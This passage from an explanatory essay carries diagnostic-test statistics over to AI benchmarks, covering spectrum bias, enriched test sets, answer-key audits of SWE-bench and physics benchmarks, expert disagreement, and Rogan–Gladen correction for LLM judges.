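A difference in prevalence can be a sign that the mix of patients has changed. Leeflang and colleagues, as summarised by Usher-Smith and colleagues, found a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of 23 meta-analyses. On average, specificity was 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points lower for each extra percentage point of prevalence. The mix of patients, rather than prevalence itself, probably explains this. A clinic where the disease is more common is also likely to see different patients without it, such as those with similar symptoms from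 another illness.

### The Epic sepsis model

Medical AI has the same problem. Pavlou and colleagues note that developers of image-reading algorithms typically begin with case-control studies, which are convenient but leave out other conditions that resemble the disease.

A well-known failure outside imaging involved a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, supplied the model to hundreds of US hospitals. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They found an area under the curve of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so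 0.5 is no better than chance.

At the alert threshold that Wong and colleagues examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Differences between the patients may explain only part of the gap between the study's results and Epic's, because the Michigan team and Epic also defined sepsis differently. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures don't describe the current version. But a hospital that bought the original could not have learned them from Epic's results, and would have needed a study on its own patients.

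### Exam questions and real requests

Developers of language models often measure medical ability with exam questions. *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, a Science News interview with the computer scientist Deborah Raji, cites a review that found only 5% of studies of language models in health care used real patient data. Most tested medical knowledge, and very few tested tasks such as summarising a conversation or writing a prescription. Raji wants developers to collect real queries from pilot projects and anonymised records from hospitals.

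An exam question is an easy case in that someone with medical training has already chosen the relevant facts and written them down. A member of the public may leave out the symptom that matters.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and four others listed the conditions that could explain each. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home. Participants had to name the possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

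When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time and did worse than the control group.

The transcripts show two reasons for the drop. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because participants hadn't told them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Second, even when the model mentioned a right answer, participants often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Better-chosen test questions would reveal the effect of incomplete messages, but only a study with real users can measure whether people act on the answers.

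Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the result. They selected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20% on the scenario itself. Simulating the participants with a language model didn't predict the result well either. The simulated users identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, and they struggled with different scenarios than people did.

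The study is limited because its participants were acting out someone else's illness and its models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results for real users. A developer could find out by repeating the study with a current model.

### Programming benchmarks

Programming benchmarks are closer to real work, but their problems are still selected. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the model receives the code as it was before the fix, along with users' description of the problem, and has to write a fix that passes automated tests. The project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the software, had already accepted a solution to every problem in the set. The set therefore excludes problems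 that nobody solved and proposals that the maintainers rejected.

*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares the benchmark's scores with maintainers' judgement. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. Maintainers don't always agree, and they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. After adjusting for this, METR found that the acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score. Roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the automated tests would not have been accepted.

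METR kept the problems the same and changed only the judge, so this gap is in addition to any effect from the selection of problems. The problems were also small. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in a harder set of tasks it had studied earlier. METR cautions that the models, unlike a human programmer, had one attempt and no feedback, and that the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well out of date.

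Making a benchmark fairer can also make it less realistic. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that people wrote these problem descriptions for colleagues, often in the middle of a long discussion, so the descriptions don't always match the automated tests. It makes sense to remove a problem that no one could solve from its description. But vague instructions are common in real programming, and a benchmark without any would overestimate how well a model copes with them. The ultrasound studies may have overestimated accuracy in a similar way by leaving out ambiguous scans.

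### Questions that an earlier model got wrong

Some test sets are unrepresentative in the other direction. Their developers build them from earlier models' failures, as OpenAI did for some of GPT-6 Astra's safety tests, or remove the questions that have become too easy, as Artificial Analysis did with AA-Omniscience.

Such a set exaggerates how often a model fails in ordinary use. It can also exaggerate the improvement from one model to the next. Suppose an old model receives 1,000 requests and gets 50 wrong, and the developer uses those 50 to test its successor.

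| | The 50 test requests | The other 950 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's errors | 50 | 0 | 50 (5%) |
| New model's errors | 20 | 30 | 50 (5%) |

The new model makes 60% fewer errors than the old one on the test set, but the two are equally reliable across all the requests. The new model makes 30 mistakes that the old one didn't, all on requests that the developer left out of the test set.

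Part of the apparent improvement can come from chance. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the old model would probably get some of the 50 right on a second attempt. The developer should at least rerun the old model and compare the new one with that result. The developer also needs a random sample of ordinary requests to find the new mistakes.

### Missing languages and groups of users

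An average over a test set doesn't measure how well a system works for people whose requests aren't in it. Suppose a model gives wrong answers to 4% of questions in English and 15% in other languages, and a fifth of its users write in other languages. A test only in English would give an error rate of 4%, but the average across all users is 6.2%. Even that average is well below the 15% error rate for people who write in other languages.

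A developer that wants to advertise its model for use in a language needs to test it on enough questions in that language to estimate a separate error rate. If a set of 1,000 questions contains only 20 in Tamil and the model gets them all right, its error rate in Tamil could still be as high as 14%.

Splitting up the results can also show why groups differ. In Elie and Coste's smear-test data, specificity was 91% for women of European origin and 81% for other women. The test was still less accurate for the second group, but origin had no independent effect once the researchers accounted for age, infection with human papillomavirus and whether the woman came for screening or by referral. A developer might find that a model does badly with one group of users because their messages are shorter, and could fix this by having the model ask more questions.

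Raji and her colleagues object that medical exam benchmarks are based on what physicians know and leave out nurses and other staff. A hospital that plans to give a model to its nurses therefore has little evidence of how well it will work for them.

### Test items seen in training

A language model is trained on a large part of the public internet, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. The model can then answer correctly from memory without being able to solve similar problems it hasn't seen.

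The effect on a score is easy to calculate in a simple case. If a model has memorised a share c of the test items and gets a share a of unfamiliar items right, its measured accuracy is

c + (1 − c) × a

A model that solves 60% of unfamiliar problems and has memorised the answers to 20% of the test would score 68%. Its measured error rate would fall from 40% to 32%, which looks like progress. Models rarely recall answers perfectly, but memorisation normally biases scores upwards.

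SWE-bench Verified's problems are particularly likely to appear in training data, because both the problems and their accepted fixes come from public projects. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark (September 2026), OpenAI said in February that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training.

Medical researchers have a similar rule for prediction models. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend developing a test on one group of patients and evaluating it on another, because a model fitted to particular patients will look more accurate on them than it is on others. AI developers can keep their test questions private or write new ones after training has finished. Outsiders can't check whether private questions are representative or whether the answers are right, though a developer can reduce this problem by letting an independent evaluator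 inspect them. New questions are easier to trust, but they don't stay new for long. A fresh set may also be harder or easier than the old one, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model had memorised the earlier questions.

### When a hard or enriched test set is legitimate

A test set doesn't always have to look like ordinary use. If one person in 100 has a disease, a study needs about 5,100 people to include 51 who are ill. Researchers can save most of that work by enriching the sample, which means deliberately including a higher proportion of ill people than they would meet in practice. This gives fair estimates of sensitivity and specificity as long as the ill and healthy participants are each typical of the ill and healthy people the test is for.

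A study doesn't give a fair predictive value when the researchers choose how many patients with and without the disease to include, because they have set the prevalence themselves. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of a rare infection, spinal abscess, that compared 63 patients who had it with 126 patients who had back pain from other causes. Five patients with an abscess and one without had all three classic symptoms, so the study reported a positive predictive value of 5 out of 6, or 83%. That would be correct only if a third of patients with back pain had an abscess. If one in 100 did, the same data would imply a predictive value of about 9%.

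An AI developer can enrich a test set with difficult cases and then correct for it. Suppose a company that sells software for summarising hospital records checks 500 summaries of short stays and 500 of long, complicated ones. It finds errors in 5 of the short-stay summaries (1%) and 60 of the others (12%). The raw error rate of 6.5% describes only this artificial mixture. If complicated stays make up 10% of a hospital's patients, the rate to expect there is

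0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 12% = 2.1%

For a hospital where 40% of stays are complicated, the overall rate is 5.4%. If the company published the two rates separately, each hospital could calculate its own overall rate. This works only if the company picked the summaries at random within each group, and if complicated stays at one hospital resemble those at another.

Sometimes a developer doesn't know how common its hard cases are in real use, so it can't correct the score to give customers an error rate. It can still use the cases to find weaknesses to fix. It can also use them to compare models that all do well on easier questions, provided it didn't select the cases by looking at the failures of one of those models.

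A biased sample can occasionally support a firm conclusion. Kohn and colleagues point out that a test with many false positives even among healthy medical students will have a serious problem with real patients. Similarly, a model that often fails on simple, clearly written questions is unlikely to do better with confused ones. The reverse argument, that a model which passes a very hard test must be safe in ordinary use, is weaker. Questions that are hard for experts may not be the ones that are hard for a model, and Bean and colleagues' participants had trouble with everyday descriptions of common illnesses.

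## What the answers are checked against

Once a developer has chosen its test cases, someone has to decide which of the system's answers are right. METR found with AI-written code that changing the judge can halve a score. FDA's guidance distinguishes four situations by whether a reference standard exists and whether researchers can use it.

### FDA's four situations

In the simplest case, a reference standard exists and every participant can receive it. The company compares its test's results with the standard's and reports sensitivity and specificity. Some AI tasks also have a reference standard. For example, if a model adds a column of figures, a spreadsheet can check the total.

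Sometimes a reference standard exists but is impractical to use on everyone, perhaps because it requires surgery. FDA then lets the company use it on only some participants, provided the calculation accounts for those who weren't tested with it. Similarly, physicians could have checked only a fraction of Pieces Technologies' summaries.

If no reference standard exists, experts may be able to construct one. A panel might agree on a set of symptoms and test results that together count as having the disease. The FDA wants the new test's label to describe this standard clearly. It also wants the panel to create the standard independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a specimen.

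*EmbodiSafety* (2026) is a benchmark of how AI that acts in the physical world, such as a robot's controller, understands and responds to risks. Its constructed standard is the consensus of two experts, who independently marked 400 responses as passes or failures and then settled their disagreements. To pass, a response had to identify the source of the risk, choose a suitable next action and, where relevant, ask the right question or state the right safety constraints. The paper compared several LLM judges with this consensus, and GPT-5 matched it best. The consensus establishes whether a response meets the benchmark's requirements, but it can't show whether the response would have prevented an accident.

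Finally, there may be no reference standard and no way to construct one. The company then can't calculate sensitivity, specificity or predictive values, because nobody knows which participants are really ill. It can only report how often its test agrees with another method.

### Percent agreement

FDA illustrates this with the same 220 people, who now take both the new test and an older, imperfect one (the comparison method). The last two columns show what the reference standard would have found, which a company in this situation would not know.

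| New test | Comparison method | People | Really ill | Really healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |
| Total | | 220 | 51 | 169 |

Positive percent agreement is the share of people positive on the comparison method who are also positive on the new test, here 40 of 44 (90.9%). Negative percent agreement is the equivalent share for negative results, here 171 of 176 (97.2%). Both are calculated in the same way as sensitivity and specificity, but they compare the new test with people's results on another method rather than with whether they have the condition. The new test's real sensitivity is 86.3%, so a company that presented the 90.9% as sensitivity would overstate it.

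The two tests agree on 211 people but are both wrong about 7 of them, including 6 ill people whom both missed. These errors can't be detected from the first three columns.

Agreement also depends on who is in the study. If the study included four times as many healthy people, positive percent agreement would fall from 90.9% to 76.8%, although neither test had changed. A larger share of the comparison method's positive results would be false, and the new test would correctly be negative for most of those.

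A single figure for overall agreement hides even more. In another of FDA's examples, two new tests each agree with the comparison method on 96.5% of 572 people. One of them picks up 40 of the 59 people whom the comparison method calls positive, and the other picks up 40 of 41. Many AI researchers, including those behind *EmbodiSafety*, also report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance:

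kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a judge and an expert each pass half of the responses, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6. Kappa is a fairer measure than raw agreement, but it can't detect cases where both raters are wrong, and the FDA discourages relying on it alone.

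An LLM judge is usually a comparison method. If it decides for itself whether medical summaries are accurate, a score of 97% means the judge accepted 97% of them. The judge and the system may have learned the same misconception from the same websites, in which case they will agree and both be wrong. The problem is smaller when the judge only has to decide whether an answer matches a key, as in SimpleQA Verified. The judge can still misread an answer, but the accuracy of the score depends mostly on the key.

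### Rechecking only the disagreements

A company with FDA's 220 results might be tempted to check the nine cases where the tests disagreed against the reference standard. The reference standard agrees with the new test in eight cases and with the comparison method in one. The company then replaces the comparison method's eight wrong results with the correct ones and recalculates. This practice is called discrepant resolution.

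| | Comparison method, or reference standard if rechecked: positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 45 | 0 |
| New test negative | 1 | 174 |

Overall agreement has risen from 95.9% to 99.5%. If the company treated the corrected columns as the truth, it would calculate a sensitivity of 45 out of 46, or 97.8%, when the real figure is 86.3%. The six ill people both tests missed are still recorded as healthy because nobody rechecked them.

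Rechecking only the disagreements can raise the measured agreement but never lower it. FDA points out that even settling them by coin flip would raise it. With nine disagreements, coin flips would match the new test four or five times on average, raising agreement to about 98%.

The nine rechecks show that the new test is right more often than the comparison method, but not by how much. FDA says that to estimate sensitivity and specificity without bias, a company must also apply the reference standard to at least some of the people on whom the tests agreed.

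An AI developer does the same thing when it reviews only the answers that its graders marked wrong. This is natural, since a strong model's failures are few and often puzzling. Some will turn out to be the graders' mistakes, and correcting them will raise the score. But the review will miss any wrong answers that the graders accepted.

### Answer keys that were wrong

Answer keys are wrong often enough that developers have good reason to check them. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 programming problems and kept 500. That review still missed many faults, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI went back to 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them,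 or about 82 problems.

Most of these faults were in the automated tests, which serve as the answer key. Some tests failed good fixes over details that weren't in the problem description. One required a function called "get_annotation", so a fix that solved the problem without using that name would fail. Others checked for features that weren't part of the description.

OpenAI chose these problems because a model had trouble with them, so the audit was mostly a search for right answers marked wrong. But GPT-5.2 had also passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve. On one of them, the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes, so it had probably passed partly from memory. METR's maintainers had also rejected many fixes that passed. The benchmark therefore made mistakes in both directions, and correcting only one kind would not have given a fair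 score. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark without publishing a corrected score.

OpenAI's next audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, was more balanced because it looked both for tests that were too strict and for tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. It examined SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, and estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

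Physics benchmarks have had similar problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six of them. One question was how long an electron took to reach a detector, but it gave neither the electron's speed nor the distance. The answer key gave 33 nanoseconds, and a model that replied the question couldn't be answered got no credit. On another question, the automatic grader gave P/(3√6) a zero because the key had the same quantity written as (√6/18)P.

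For four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed and none of the 252 it had passed, which is very close to discrepant resolution. They attributed 238 of the 250 failures to the question, the answer key or the grader. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, they removed 86 of the 202 questions as faulty. The model had failed all 86 in the run used to select them, and had passed 104 of the 116 that remained. Its average score then rose from 47.3% to 78.7% in new runs.

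Some of that increase is surely real, because a wrong answer key marks correct answers as failures. Ansari and colleagues note that the model had often solved the questions they removed. But removing only questions that a model has failed would raise its score even if the reviewers had picked them at random.

Their other two audits avoid this problem because the reviewers examined every question, whatever the model had answered. In CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids, they found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader. Dropping one question can't explain such a large rise, so this is much better evidence that faulty questions and answer keys had made the model look less able than it was.

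*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with answers supplied by the physicists who contributed the problems. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have made several mistakes, but when the contributors looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these errors, Astra's answers were right in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

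Chandra and colleagues describe no similar review of the answers that had matched the key from the start, so on FDA's reasoning the correction could only have raised Astra's score. The distortion is probably very small. Most of the answers were long decimals or sequences of numbers that are hard to guess, so a model that reached the same one had almost certainly done the same calculation, though it could still match a wrong answer by making the same mistake as the physicist. Leaving the matches unchecked is much riskier with multiple-choice questions, because a model can match a wrong key by luck.

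### When the system helps to decide the truth

FDA also objects to a comparison procedure that depends on the new test's own result. For example, a laboratory might order a second opinion only when the new test is positive, then use the combined verdict to decide who is ill. A standard created this way is likely to favour the new test.

The extreme case in AI is a model that grades its own answers. If its summary wrongly lists a drug as safe in pregnancy, the same error may lead it to grade the summary as correct. A judge model from the same developer is a less extreme case, but it may share some of the system's errors because the two may have been trained on much of the same data. If the system makes ten false statements and the judge would make the same error in six of them, the judge can catch at most four.

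The circularity is easy to miss when AI only assists the people who decide. In the four one-sided physics audits, the reviewers saw the question, the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review. A reviewer who has read a fluent argument that the key is wrong may be quicker to agree with it. Chandra and colleagues report that some of their contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems. If a contributor and Astra relied on similar models, a match between their answers is weaker evidence that both are right. Chandra and colleagues also found two questions that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, and adjusted the key to accept the choices they had seen in the agents' answers. That is fair to the agents, but the key was no longer independent of the results.

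OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro partly tests whether this matters. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which were then reviewed by investigator agents based on Codex, the company's own coding system, and by a panel of five engineers per task. The engineers formed a view of each task before reading the automated analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, compared with 200 from the agents and the researcher who supervised them. The largest difference was in tests that were too weak, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

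A weak test inflates the scores of AI coding systems, so the agents missed more of the faults that benefit systems like them. This may not be favouritism, because the agents' review was more cautious overall, and an incomplete fix can be hard for anyone to spot. Still, a developer relying on the agents alone would have underestimated the number of undeserved passes. The engineers also did not review the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

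### When experts disagree

Many AI outputs have no answer key, so developers ask experts to judge them, and experts often disagree. In the four one-sided physics audits, two reviewers looked at 196 of the questions, which were supposed to have definite answers. They agreed on whether the model, the grader or the question was at fault in only 71% of cases.

Agreement can be much lower on matters of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

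To produce the labels, ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of colleagues in another pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label, and the 77% is how often scores from the other discussion pair agreed with it.

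The 60% and 77% figures both measure agreement with one confident expert, although *TASTE* calls them accuracy. They also apply only to the clearer cases, because the filtering removed pairs that the experts found close or were unsure about. A model or a researcher would probably agree with the labels less often on an ordinary mix of proposals.

A simple calculation shows how much room this leaves for error in the labels. Assume that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts agree if they are both right or both wrong, so

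agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Two experts who make errors independently would agree 77% of the time if each picked the better proposal about 87% of the time. A model that always picked the better proposal would then match the labels only about 87% of the time, and the benchmark would count its other choices as mistakes. If the experts tend to make the same errors, they could be right less than 87% of the time and still agree 77% of the time.

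The gap between 60% and 77% is also uncertain. A model that guessed would have about a 4% chance of matching at least 60% of the 92 labels. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, so if they had all guessed, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one did that well. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which is a reason to think it wasn't just lucky.

The recorded discussions help show whether better labels are possible. In about a third of the disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing or didn't know about earlier work. More time would help with these. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. But in another 44% of the disagreements, the researchers expected different experimental results or gave different weight to qualities such as importance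 and novelty. An experiment might settle a dispute about results, but a dispute about what matters may have no right answer, in which case no panel can construct a reference standard. A developer could instead report how the experts were divided and how often the model's answers matched each group's.

### When the system may know more than its graders

A model will disagree with its graders whether it is better or worse than they are, and FDA says no statistical method can distinguish the two cases. As models improve, more of their apparent errors will be cases like Astra's, so a developer that relies on the answer key alone will underestimate the models. But a developer that sides with the model whenever it disagrees with the key can no longer detect the model's mistakes.

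It helps to ask questions whose answers people can check even if they couldn't produce them. For example, a mathematician who can't find a proof can still check one with proof-checking software. Chandra and colleagues rewrote questions with algebraic answers to have numerical ones, so that they could grade responses by simple comparison instead of using an LLM judge.

If experts have to decide, they should see the model's answer as late as possible. In the audits of CMT-Benchmark and a harder benchmark called CritPt, reviewers were instructed to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution. A developer could also show the expert the key's answer and the model's side by side, without labels. The expert still needs to see the model's argument at some point, because a subtle error in the key may be nearly impossible to find until someone points it out. The expert should then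 redo the disputed step instead of judging which argument sounds better. The same experts should also check some of the answers that matched the key, without being told which ones matched.

FDA allows a reference standard to include clinical follow-up, in which doctors wait to see whether a patient becomes ill. Similarly, researchers could carry out a sample of the research proposals in *TASTE* and see which produce useful results. That would take months, and people might still disagree about which results were useful, but it would not depend on the experts' first impressions.

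When an answer key changes, the developer should publish the score under both versions, along with how many answers it rechecked and how it chose them. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should report what has changed about a test whenever they revise a score. If the best available way to establish the correct answers is to ask another model or a few experts, the developer can still publish the result, but should call it agreement with that model or those experts.

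## Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

An LLM judge isn't a reference standard, but a developer can still use one to estimate a hallucination rate if the developer knows how often the judge is wrong. Measuring this requires people to label a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. Automatic and human grading can differ greatly. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked language models to recommend films, toys and local businesses, and counted a recommendation as a hallucination if it wasn't in the catalogue. In one sample of toys, a popular text-matching rule found 94% of the titles in Amazon's catalogue, while a person checking the same titles found 49%.

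### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Suppose a judge flags 80% of hallucinations (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of sound answers (its specificity). It grades 10,000 answers, of which 200 (2%) are hallucinations. It flags 160 of the hallucinations and 490 of the 9,800 sound answers. The developer sees 650 flags, an apparent hallucination rate of 6.5%. Even if the model never hallucinated, the judge would flag 5% of its answers.

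Every flagged answer is either a hallucination or sound. By the law of total probability, the share of answers that the judge flags is therefore

p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

where π is the true hallucination rate, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. Collecting the terms that contain π gives

p = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × π

and solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

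Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The numerator is the flagged share minus the share the judge would flag if there were no hallucinations, here 6.5% − 5% = 1.5%. The denominator is how much the flagged share rises, in percentage points, for each extra percentage point of hallucinations, here 0.75. Dividing 1.5% by 0.75 gives the true rate of 2%.

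The denominator is called Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags sound answers at the same rate as hallucinations. When J is 0, the formula divides by zero, so no correction is possible.

Uncorrected rates also distort comparisons. If a new model halves the true rate from 4% to 2%, this judge's figure falls only from 8% to 6.5%, which hides most of the relative improvement. When the true rate is above 20%, this judge's figure is too low instead of too high, because the hallucinations it misses outnumber the correct answers it wrongly flags. When half the answers are hallucinations, it reports 42.5%.

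### How precise the corrected rate is

In practice the developer has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a collection of answers with both a human label and a verdict from the judge. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge has graded, m₀ the number of sound answers in the calibration set, and m₁ the number of hallucinations in it. The first term is the uncertainty in the share of answers flagged. The second comes from the estimate of specificity, and the third from the estimate of sensitivity. Dividing by J² increases all three, so a J of 0.5 quadruples the variance.

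Suppose the judge has graded 10,000 answers and the calibration set contains 100 hallucinations and 100 sound answers. The standard error of the corrected rate is 2.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval around 2% runs from below zero to 7.6%. More than 98% of the variance comes from the specificity term, because nearly all the answers are sound and a small error in estimating the false alarm rate applies to all of them. Judging another million answers would hardly reduce the standard error. Labelling 2,000 sound answers instead of 100 would reduce it to 0.7 points.

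Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a procedure for applying the correction to LLM judges. They measure accuracy instead of hallucinations, so sensitivity here is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Their confidence interval uses the variance above, after adding one success and one failure to each count in the calibration set so that a judge that made no mistakes on ten examples isn't treated as perfect. They simulated a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones. The corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected score rarely did.

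Lee and colleagues also explain how to divide the labelling between hallucinations and sound answers. The developer first labels about ten of each, estimates the judge's error rates from them, and then labels more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. When hallucinations are rare, the sound answers contribute more. For the judge with 80% sensitivity, the variance is lowest with about 27 labelled sound answers for each labelled hallucination.

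In one of their simulated examples, the judge accepts 30% of a model's answers, and Lee and colleagues estimate that an interval narrower than 10 percentage points takes about 200 labels. This case is favourable because the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers, so it would accept 30% even if every answer were wrong. The corrected accuracy is therefore zero, and they cut the interval off there. The estimate is also rough, since their formula gives an interval from 0% to about 13% with 100 labels of each kind. If the judge accepted 70% of the answers, the same labels would give an interval from 59% to 76%. On real data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, their intervals for six models' win rates were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

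Collecting labelled hallucinations can take a lot of work. If 2% of answers contain hallucinations, people would have to read about 5,000 random answers to find 100. By then they would know the hallucination rate to within about 0.4 percentage points and wouldn't need the judge to estimate it.

### When the error rates don't carry over

A developer could save that work by reusing hallucinations from an earlier project. As with other enriched samples, the high share of hallucinations in the calibration set wouldn't in itself bias the correction, because the correction uses only the judge's sensitivity and specificity from that set. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the share of correct answers differed between the calibration and test data.

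The correction works only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set as on the answers being tested, and the spectrum effect is a reason to doubt that it does. A judge might clear short, simple answers more reliably than long, technical ones. In the example with a true rate of 2%, suppose the judge's specificity is 97% on the calibration set but 95% on the answers being tested. The corrected rate would be 4.5%. If its specificity were 93% on the calibration set instead, the corrected rate would be −0.7%.

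Impossible results like this do happen. Ravikumar had only three labelled hallucinations for the film catalogue, and the corrected hallucination rates there for three of the four models were below zero. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven LLM judges pairs of answers in which one answer had a planted error. They used each judge's error rates on the full set to correct its scores overall and for four kinds of error. Of the 35 corrected scores, 30 were above 100%, and one reached 174%.

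Li and colleagues attribute the scores above 100% on individual kinds of error to those subsets being easier for the judges than the full set. But five of the seven overall scores were also above 100%, which easier subsets can't explain. Rogan and Gladen's formula was probably the wrong one to use, because it estimates how common something is among the cases being judged, while Li and colleagues were correcting the judges' own accuracy.

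A developer who gets a negative rate can see that something has gone wrong, but a corrected rate of 4.5% looks normal even if it is wrong, so readers need to know where the calibration data came from. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports this. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, then corrected the results with a calibration set of 164 labelled pairs. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. None of the labelled pairs came from two human reviewers, so the paper says that applying the same error rates to such pairs is plausible but untested.

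### Comparing two models

Calibrating a judge once and using it on every model takes less work than recalibrating it for each one, but the judge may be more accurate on one model's answers than another's. Suppose two models both hallucinate 2% of the time. The judge clears 95% of the first model's sound answers but only 93% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes in a less familiar style. It flags 6.5% of the first model's answers and about 8.5% of the second's. If the developer corrects both rates with the first model's calibration data, the first comes out at 2% and the second at 4.6%. The correction widens the gap from about 2 percentage points to 2.6, even though the true rates are equal.

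*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this, using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Method, with Mistral Large as judge | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
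| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made the error much worse, and its interval did not indicate that the sign was wrong. Separate calibration removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful.

The judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, so checking J separately for each model would have revealed the problem. Fiedler recommends reporting both values and their difference. But this check can miss smaller problems. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval of 3.0 to 15.6.

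A correction with no obvious fault can also leave a comparison unresolved. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the difference between two test conditions and obtained an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points. More calibration data would narrow the interval, but couldn't establish that the judge's error rates on the 288 audited items also apply to the 300 items in the comparison.

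### When there are no flags to correct

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An LLM judge scored the agent's conversations, and an automatic gate selected which ones to report as failures. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported none, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects.

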